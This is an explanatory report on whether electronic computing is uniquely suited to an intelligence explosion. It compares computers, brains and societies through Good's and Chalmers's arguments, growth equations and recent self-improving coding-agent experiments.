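# Is Electronic Computing Uniquely Suited to Rapid Growth in Intelligence? Computers, Brains and Societies Compared

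## What is being compared, and what "unique" could mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which a system's ability to solve problems grows faster and faster because each gain helps produce the next. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most people who write about it picture the explosion happening in computers. But brains also learn, and so, in a looser sense, do societies, which hold far more knowledge than any of their members. Computers may have something that brains and societies lack, or writers on the subject may simply have assumed the explosion would happen in computers. Deciding between these possibilities requires first clarifying what "unique" means, then looking at facts about all three.

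A substrate is the physical or social medium in which thinking and learning take place. This report compares three kinds: biological brains, human societies and organisations (people linked by language and institutions), and computers. Cognitive capability is how well a system solves problems across many domains. This report uses "intelligence" to mean the same thing, without claiming that one number captures it.

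### Genes, teaching and software

Brains improve over generations through natural selection. If people with a gene variant that makes learning slightly easier have more surviving children than their neighbours, the variant becomes more common, and after many generations most of the population may carry it. This process has no designer and each round takes a human generation, but the results can be large. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that minor differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes went with an enormous difference in technology.

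Societies gain capability by teaching. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not have to invent writing or arithmetic, because a teacher passed them on. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) points out that the scribe also did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy; the accounting system as a whole could do more than the person running it. The paper uses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term "cultural ratchet" for the underlying process, in which knowledge builds up across generations and no individual has to reconstruct all of it.

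With software, someone revises the code and everyone can run the new version. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests how well each new model can do such revision. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The model rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for the model of May 2025 and about 52 times for the model of April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. This is a narrow kind of improvement, because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

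These families overlap, which complicates comparison. Societies consist of brains, and large language models learn from text that societies produced. For most of AI's history, people also drove every step of its development, so computers' past record largely reflects what human institutions achieved with them.

### What counts as an explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

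People now use the phrase for growth of quite different shapes. Take some measure of capability that doubles every twelve months, and let AI begin to help with the research. The measure may go on doubling at a steady but quicker pace, say every six months. That is just faster growth. Or each doubling may take less time than the one before, so that growth keeps accelerating. (An ordinary exponential curve also gets steeper on a graph, but its doubling time stays the same.) If the doubling times shrink quickly enough, they add up to a finite total, and the curve passes every level before a fixed date. That is growth without limit in finite time, or a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Some invented figures show how far apart these are:

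| Kind of growth | Months taken by successive doublings | Doublings after 2 years | Doublings after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 2 | 10 |
| Faster growth | 6, 6, 6, 6 … | 4 | 20 |
| Growth that keeps accelerating | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … | 3 | about 12,000 |
| Growth without limit in finite time | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | no limit | – |

In the accelerating case the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so capability stays finite at every date. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before, capability would become infinite after 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats growth between exponential and singular as important and neglected. The ten-year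 column suggests why, since the accelerating curve is still behind the merely faster one after two years but exceeds every familiar quantity after ten, without reaching a singularity.

Hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely capable, because something would run out first and growth would level off in an S-curve. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, therefore uses "singularity" for any explosion that works through Good's mechanism, whether or not the mathematics goes to infinity. That broader usage makes more sense for comparing substrates, since no physical system could meet the strict definition for long.

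The cause of growth matters as much as the shape of its curve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that "effective compute", the computing power used for AI adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. The estimate is the product of three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. This growth is very fast, but its rate is roughly steady, and much of it comes from investors' money. It becomes an explosion only if more capable AI starts to raise the rate itself.

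That feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Authors define it differently. Forethought includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon taper off. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Under the broader definition, the process has already begun, but we can't infer from that alone whether an intelligence explosion will occur.

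Speed also complicates the comparison, especially when one of the substrates is electronic. Chalmers separates an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think the same thoughts ever more quickly. In a 1996 argument that Chalmers quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. Once AI systems do the designing, their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they now work twice as fast, then six months, then three, and the whole series ends after four years, without the designers having to become more intelligent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, argues that a speed explosion would inevitably accompany a technological singularity, while an intelligence explosion only might. It adds that minds that speed up along with everything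 else should see progress continue at its normal pace.

Whether a society can count as intelligent is disputed. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no individual can, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. Genewein and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They define a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which places such organisations on the same scale. Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion does not need the notion of intelligence, only some capacity that brings with it a greater ability to create systems with more of that capacity. That capacity need not include conversation, so Bostrom's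 objection matters little here and societies belong in the comparison. Whether they do amplify themselves in this way is an empirical question.

### "Only computers" and "computers by themselves"

The sentence "computing alone permits an intelligence explosion" can mean two things. The uniqueness claim is that no substrate other than computing could support one. The sufficiency claim is that computing could support one by itself, without matching growth in factories, experiments or human institutions.

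A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might accept uniqueness but not sufficiency, believing that brains and societies will never have an intelligence explosion and that computers would stall unless chip factories multiplied along with them. Someone else might accept sufficiency but not uniqueness, believing that better software could set off an explosion in a data centre with no new hardware, and that genetic engineers could set one off in brains too.

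Evidence about one claim often has no bearing on the other. Anthropic names the pace of chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid as possible limits on AI progress. If those limits bind, the case for sufficiency weakens, but there is no new reason to think brains or societies could grow explosively. The direct test of sufficiency is self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth that keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. Testing uniqueness requires looking at the other substrates.

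The claim that computers are unique can be stronger or weaker. The strongest version is that only computers could *ever* have an intelligence explosion. A single workable route through brains or societies would refute it, however slow. The philosopher David Pearce describes a possible route in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, in which genetically engineered people design more capable people, who do the same in turn, over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. This would refute the strongest version if it could happen and each round added more than the last.

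The same scenario doesn't weaken a more moderate claim, that only computers could undergo an intelligence explosion *within years*. That claim depends on generation time, the time from one improvement to the next that builds on it. A newborn needs two decades or more to become a genetic engineer, so an opponent of the moderate claim needs a process with a shorter generation time. Pearce proposes one of these too, in which adults edit their own genes, beginning later this century, and use their improved minds to plan further edits. Its speed would depend on biology and medical testing. Chalmers allows decades for each step beyond human-level AI, but calls "within years" a reasonable guess.

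The weakest claim is that computers would achieve rapid growth in intelligence *first*. This is a forecast, and it depends on funding and law as well as on the substrates themselves. The outcome once looked less certain than it does now. In 2011 Anna Salamon and a co-author circulated an *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* that concentrated on digital minds, and one reader replied that printing living brain tissue looked like the quicker way to "intelligence on demand". Computers have since pulled far ahead. Their lead is strong evidence for the weakest claim but hardly any for the bold one, because computers could be first even if other substrates were able to follow.

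### Electronic, digital, programmable

The word "computer" usually refers to a machine that is electronic, digital and programmable, but a machine can have some of these properties without the others. An electronic machine carries its signals as currents and voltages in circuits. A digital machine stores information in a fixed set of distinct states, such as 0 and 1, so the information can be copied exactly. A programmable machine does something different when someone changes its stored instructions, without being rebuilt.

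In the uniqueness claim, "computing" means machines that are electronic, digital and programmable, as ordinary computers are. These properties don't always occur together. An amplifier circuit wired to solve one equation is electronic but neither digital nor programmable. A simple digital watch is electronic and digital, but its owner cannot turn it into a calculator. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, would have been digital and programmable, but it used gears and punched cards instead of electronics. DNA is also digital, since it stores information in four chemical letters that cells copy with few errors, and so is written language.

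The advantages people ascribe to computers have different sources. Pearce, who disputes the view that digital machines will replace us, grants that software runs ever faster and on more than one kind of hardware, that people can copy it without limit, and that programmers can edit, test and debug it quickly and cheaply. The speed comes from electronics. Copying software without limit and moving it between machines depend on digital storage, while editing it cheaply depends on programmability. A living brain has none of these advantages to the same degree. A faster brain, or one that people could edit, would narrow one gap but leave the others.

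The founding arguments are much less specific about the kind of system involved. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and declined to guess what principles later ones would use. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows for a superintelligence made of "cultured cortical tissue". Chalmers remarks that the idea does not require an AI to be a computational system of any sort. When Salamon and her co-author introduced the term "digital intelligence", a reader objected that their definition did not require anything to be digital. Another reader answered that digital copies, unlike analogue ones, do not degrade. The second reader gave the right kind of argument for computers by naming a property and saying what it is good for.

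### Where the main authors stand

Bostrom and Chalmers both favour non-biological systems, but neither calls them the only possibility. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists five plausible routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a whole brain in software, enhanced biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom still expects digital minds to have ten kinds of advantage over biological ones. Chalmers accepts that enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion, but suspects that any enhancement with a biological core would be at most its first stage, because brains are limited in speed and architecture.

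Pearce puts biology at the centre, with people rewriting their own genes. Computers still have a large role, since Pearce expects people to use AI to simulate each genetic change before making it. Pearce is arguing more against machines replacing people than for relying on biology without computers.

In the AI Podcast interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, AI researcher François Chollet considers the larger system around any single mind. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but argues that it typically does not end in explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This argument bears first on sufficiency. Evans and colleagues also reject the idea of one machine pulling ahead on its own, but they do expect an explosion. They argue that earlier explosions came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing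 and bureaucracy, and that the next will come from a society of humans and AI agents in which most of the minds are non-biological. However, they use "explosion" to mean the appearance of a new collective unit of thought, which might happen without any lasting acceleration. The history they describe therefore does not by itself show that societies can explode in Good's sense.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, the standard mathematical form of growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, is a strong assumption. It is at least as strong an assumption for neurons or institutions as for chips.

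## The argument from Good and Chalmers, premise by premise

Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Chalmers later restated it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version depends on computers at fewer points than one might expect.

Chalmers's argument starts from human-level AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and ends at superintelligence. A superintelligence, in his sense, must exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

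| Premise | What it claims | What an opponent has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Human-level AI will exist within centuries | Something in the brain, or in its evolution, is beyond the reach of engineers |
| Extension | AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades | Humans are at or near a peak of intelligence, or their ability to create intelligence gives out at exactly their own level |
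| Amplification | Superintelligence will follow within further decades | Beyond some point, greater intelligence stops bringing enough extra ability to design intelligent systems, or the steps take too long |

Each premise assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision to stop could prevent this. Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely.

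### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, and people would find themselves on a planet where it succeeded however rare such planets were.

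Neither argument requires the resulting system to be a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. Good thought that early small prototypes might use DNA.

The extension premise rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If such a method produces human-level AI, a somewhat better version of it should produce something above human level. Good had considered this issue in the 1960s. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine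 at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, an option that parents do not have.

### The proportionality thesis

The explosion comes from the amplification premise. Suppose one system creates another that is 10% more intelligent. If each new system uses its extra intelligence to create a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 rounds. The series keeps going on the assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever a system's intelligence goes up, its ability to design other intelligent systems goes up in proportion. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

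The thesis needs to hold for only one kind of system, and only for as many rounds of improvement as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also depends on how intelligence is measured, since the same series appears to grow much more slowly on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

He offers little evidence for the thesis. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is little help in judging whether the gains would continue through many rounds. Thorstad also objects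 that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries, he suggests, were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. The next round would also require Turing's machines to design something themselves, and it is not obvious that they could.

These objections undermine the evidence for the thesis but don't show that it is false. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on the thesis, and regretted that none of his commentators had focused on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the condition a mathematical form and finds that an explosion in software requires the returns from more efficient AI and the returns from more capable AI both to exceed a threshold.

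Thorstad expects the thesis to fail partly because discoveries in almost any field get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. He thinks this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them. If he is right, it would also slow an intelligence explosion among genetically enhanced people or research institutes. It is therefore a reason to doubt intelligence explosions in general, but not a reason to think computers are less special than they seemed.

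### The argument without "intelligence"

For readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing, Chalmers runs the argument on a capacity G that amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. For any system, let G′ be the highest level of G that the system could give to something it creates. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
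- In the line of systems that follows, a system with δ times as much G as another also has at least δ times as much G′.

Let G₀ be the human level of G, and suppose that the first system people create has a level of δG₀, where δ is greater than 1. Its G′ is then at least δ times ours, so it can create a system with at least δ²G₀. After *n* rounds the level is at least δⁿG₀, which grows without limit. The link between G and H can be much looser, as long as enough G brings any given level of H. If a hundredfold gain in H takes a thousandfold gain in G, the 10% series needs 73 rounds to reach it instead of 49.

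None of these conditions refers to chips or programs. Chalmers's own example of G is programming ability, but G could equally be genetic engineers' ability to produce more skilful genetic engineers, or research institutes' ability to found better institutes. An opponent has to deny either that any such capacity amplifies itself or that its growth would increase other important capacities. For instance, programming ability might grow explosively while the ability to make peace hardly changed.

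Experiments with self-modifying programs now measure something like G and H separately. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that a coding agent's score on programming tests does not match its potential for further self-improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built programs with one part that does a task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The programs first practised judging research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The researchers then transferred parts of these programs to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems.

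The grading score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 when only the rewriting part was moved across, and by 0.10 when only the task part was. Some of the larger gain must have come from learning to give answers in the required format, because the starting program scored zero for failing to do so. The smaller figure is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.56. Still, the results suggest that skill at a task and skill at making improvements need not go together, which is Thorstad's worry about the Turing example. This is a problem for the version of the argument in which intelligence plays both roles. The results fit the version with G and H better, since the ability to improve programs carried over to a new subject.

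### Which methods are extendible?

Computers become relevant to the argument when Chalmers asks which methods of creating intelligence people could extend. Programmers can improve almost any program, so if they wrote a human-level AI directly, a better one should soon follow. He expects the same of machine learning, where researchers can improve the learning algorithm, and of artificial evolution, where they can improve the process that varies and selects AI systems. He doesn't think people could clearly extend biological reproduction, the standard way of creating human-level intelligence, because better sex would not produce highly intelligent babies.

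Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail, is not clearly extendible either. Once the simulation is faithful, making it more faithful does not make it more intelligent. Emulations might still help, for example by running fast enough to speed up the search for a better method. But an emulation runs on a computer, so whether a method is extendible does not depend only on whether it uses computing or biology.

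Chalmers also allows that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible. A programmer can change a learning algorithm and test the result within days or even hours. A genetic engineer would have to find out which changes help, make them safely, and wait for a child to grow up. The practical difference is large, but it is one of degree and doesn't establish that biology lacks an extendible method in principle.

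In his reply to critics, Chalmers makes the requirement even easier to meet. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the extension premise needs only a small, finite improvement, and that the amplification premise doesn't depend on extendibility at all. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, so no single method has to be extendible indefinitely. By that standard, a genetic technique that took people modestly beyond the most intelligent human alive today would satisfy the extension premise for biology, as a better learning algorithm does for AI. Whether those people could then find the next technique is a question about proportionality.

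### What makes it "soon"

The argument for amplification leaves open how long each round takes. To conclude that superintelligence will come "soon after" AI passes human level, Chalmers also assumes that the AI will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each round will take much less time. This is the other place where computing matters, and it could make an enormous difference. Forty-nine rounds take about 1,200 years if each lasts 25 years, roughly a human generation, and about four years if each lasts a month. If the rounds also get shorter, as in the speed-doubling model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, growth can be faster still. Forethought shows that even extraordinary gains per round cannot produce a mathematical singularity unless the rounds shorten quickly enough.

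The argument depends heavily on timescale, as an exchange between Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson shows. Hanson argued that existing trends would lead to superintelligence anyway. He cited the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, and the way culture keeps adding to what people can do. Chalmers replied that IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years at that rate, which would take people past today's human level but nowhere near superintelligence. Hanson also argued that human societies had already made a gain as large as the gap between mouse and human. Chalmers responded that this took about 100,000 years, and that Hanson gave no reason to expect another such gain within centuries.

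Chalmers claims in this exchange that culture would be too slow in reaching superintelligence, not that it could never get there. This supports the moderate version of the uniqueness claim, that only computers could undergo an explosion within years, but not the strongest version. Hanson gives the substrate little weight. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, responding to a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he writes that their concerns "depend little on how artificial will be our descendants".

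Fast hardware also gives computers another way to surpass us if the proportionality thesis fails. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even without better algorithms. The example is extreme, since five years is about 160 million seconds. But population growth could only add more human minds, none of which would work at anything like that speed.

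### Why biology might be only a first stage

The enhancements Chalmers has in mind could come through genetics, drugs, surgery or education. He expects systems not based on brains to outperform brain-based ones eventually, because the brain is limited in speed and architecture. People would then replace the biological core or design new systems.

That is a reason to expect machines to overtake enhanced brains, but it does not show that enhancement would stall before then, and Chalmers gives no estimate of how far enhancement could go. Even if brains have a limit, an explosion could happen before they reach it. Chalmers also calls a system biological if it is based on DNA, but counts a brain with computer implants as artificial. An explosion among people with such implants would therefore count as an AI explosion, even though living brains remained part of every mind.

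### Schools, kennels, firms and compilers

Teaching is a case where it isn't obvious whether the method is extendible. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher pointed out to Chalmers that Good's reasoning might apply there too. If we could train a "superteacher," better than any existing teacher, that person could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Better schooling can produce more capable adults, but Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of teacher training would produce a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better would produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and suggests that the capacity of the brain may cause diminishing returns. Each new class has much the same kind of brain as the last, whereas an AI designer can change the learning system itself as well as how it is trained.

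Selective breeding looks extendible by Chalmers's definition, since dog breeders could probably produce cleverer dogs, and could get further by selecting more strictly or for more generations. Its weakness is instead that the dogs would never choose the parents of the next litter, so their extra intelligence would not improve the breeding. If people bred themselves for intelligence, their cleverer children could improve the method, but, ethics aside, each generation would still have to wait for the next to grow up. Chalmers notes that evolution is an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but sets it aside because he has a more direct kind of creation in mind.

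A firm that reorganises itself has feedback from the start, since a better-run firm may also plan its next reorganisation better. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), Hanson and Yudkowsky consider an imaginary company that expects its costs to fall so far that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answers that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. An ordinary reorganisation is far more modest. It helps the same people work together better, and once it has removed the worst obstacles, further gains have to come from new people, tools or ideas.

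Compilers show that running on a computer is not enough for a program to keep improving itself. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can carry out, and many compilers can translate their own code. If programmers give such a compiler a better technique for producing fast programs, it can translate its own code into a faster compiler. But when the faster compiler translates the same code again, it produces an identical copy, so the improvement stops after one round. Programmers can keep adding better techniques, but inventing them takes a different skill from translating code.

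*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that invents some of its own improvements. It rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. Rewriting itself is also a programming task, so an agent that becomes better at programming can become better at the next rewrite. But people wrote the component that examines past results and selects what to improve, and the agent could not change it. Zhang and colleagues later built hyperagents, which can revise that component too. However, the underlying language model stayed frozen, and they do not claim to have shown that the improvement accelerates itself.

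## How returns and cycle time set the speed of growth

Coding agents have raised their own scores by rewriting themselves, but we can't tell from a rising score whether the next rise will come sooner than the last. That depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one, and on how long the next one takes. Economists and computer scientists have written equations for both, and these equations aren't specific to computers.

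### The growth exponent

Let A be some measure of capability and dA/dt the amount it gains per unit of time. The usual starting point is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent, r, sets how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. A system with twice the capability improves twice as fast when r is 1 and four times as fast when r is 2. When r is 0, its capability doesn't affect its progress, as when outsiders do all the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as an elasticity, the percentage by which progress rises when capability rises by 1%. In this equation the elasticity is r.

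The table starts A at 1 and sets k to 1 per year:

| Growth exponent r | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | just under 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

If the exponent is below 1, capability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is exactly 1, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) calculated that a curve with an exponent of 1 + 1/n reaches infinity in year n, so an exponent of 1.01 takes a century. For a long time that curve would be hard to tell from an exponential one. After ten years both would have grown more than 20,000-fold,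 and it would be only 1.7 times as high as the exponential.

Some equations produce growth between that of an exponent of 1 and that of any higher exponent. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log(A), so it rises slightly as A grows. Then dA/dt = kA log(A), and growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoided infinite knowledge in a finite world.

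The exponent may also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to fall if a scarce input, such as data or computing power, starts to hold research back. An exponent above 1 may therefore produce only a spurt of growth.

### When better software means more researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that makes an explosion look unlikely:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

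A is now the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, doubling the level of technology reduces the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve to about 76% of what it was.

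With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress slows. Jones explained steady technological growth by a growing population. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology eventually grows by 3% a year, or 1.5 times as fast. This multiplier is λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, call this ratio r, although it is not the growth exponent. They show that a feedback loop accelerates when doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because the loop can then produce the next doubling of inputs in less time.

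AI changes where the researchers come from. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A measure their efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power provides. If their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

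With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the growth exponent rises from 0.6 to 1.2, so growth that would have slowed now accelerates, even though ideas are just as hard to find and researchers duplicate one another's work just as much. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, the exponent is 0.8 and growth still slows. The boundary between slowing and accelerating growth is where λ equals β. At that point the growth exponent and the returns to research effort both equal 1, but elsewhere they differ.

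Toby Ord of Oxford University notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more capable.

The substitution L = CA does not fit human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, and then add the loops together. By that rule, if technology that is 1% better brings *e*% more researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β + λ*e*. For AI on fixed chips, *e* is 1, because a 1% gain in efficiency yields 1% more labour from the same chips. For people, *e* is close to 0 over a few years. A better microscope helps existing biologists, which the A^(1−β) term already includes, but it does not add biologists. Over centuries,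 better farming did support more people who could have new ideas, but those people had to be born and raised. With the same λ and β as before, *e* would have to exceed two-thirds for growth to accelerate.

Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) shows the same contrast in a simpler model. Each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend of regular doublings in computing power. If computers do the work instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the growth exponent goes from 1 to 2 and speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec thought the assumed link between knowledge and speed was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If speed grows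 only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential even when computers do the work.

Giving people faster computers is a much weaker form of feedback. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines engineers at the chip-maker Intel working with much older or much newer computers than they had. He guesses that the doubling time for chips would have changed from 18 months to somewhere between 17 and 19, since computing speed was not what limited the engineers. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits the equation, because faster computers would have given Intel better tools without adding engineers.

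Some doubt that Jones's model is the right starting point. Economists often support it with evidence that improving particular products takes ever more research. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that this evidence also fits another theory, in which entrepreneurs replace a product with a new one once it becomes too hard to improve. If that theory is right, the difficulty measured within one product line may overstate β for technology as a whole.

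It is also doubtful that the other exponent, λ, is constant. If it were, enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

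Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. If such tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied which of these is realistic.

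### How long each round takes

The first nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a round can affect the speed of growth. In Chicago in December 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains that the reaction doubled every two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes a little over 1,150 generations in both cases, but the prompt reaction would have been 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky does not claim that minds resemble uranium, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that grows by a fixed ratio each round.

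*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a similar delay into a model of AI research. The model's "recursive reproduction number", R, is the ratio of how strongly an improvement helps later research to how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or computing power can speed up that growth, but only to a limit of ln(R) divided by the delay, which is equivalent to multiplying by R once per cycle. With R at 1.5, the extra improvement can grow by at most 125% a year if the delay is six months, and by at most 1.6% a year if it is 25 years.

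In the equations so far, every tiny gain in A immediately raises the rate of further gains. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work on the next one. This wait is the generation time, and Ord asks whether a loop with such delays could ever produce infinite growth.

Suppose each generation takes one year and adds A² to capability, A. In the continuous equation dA/dt = A², capability starting at 1 becomes infinite after one year. In yearly steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability never becomes infinite. Larger gains wouldn't change this, because only a finite number of one-year generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

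Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. This is possible if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, because their total length grows without limit.

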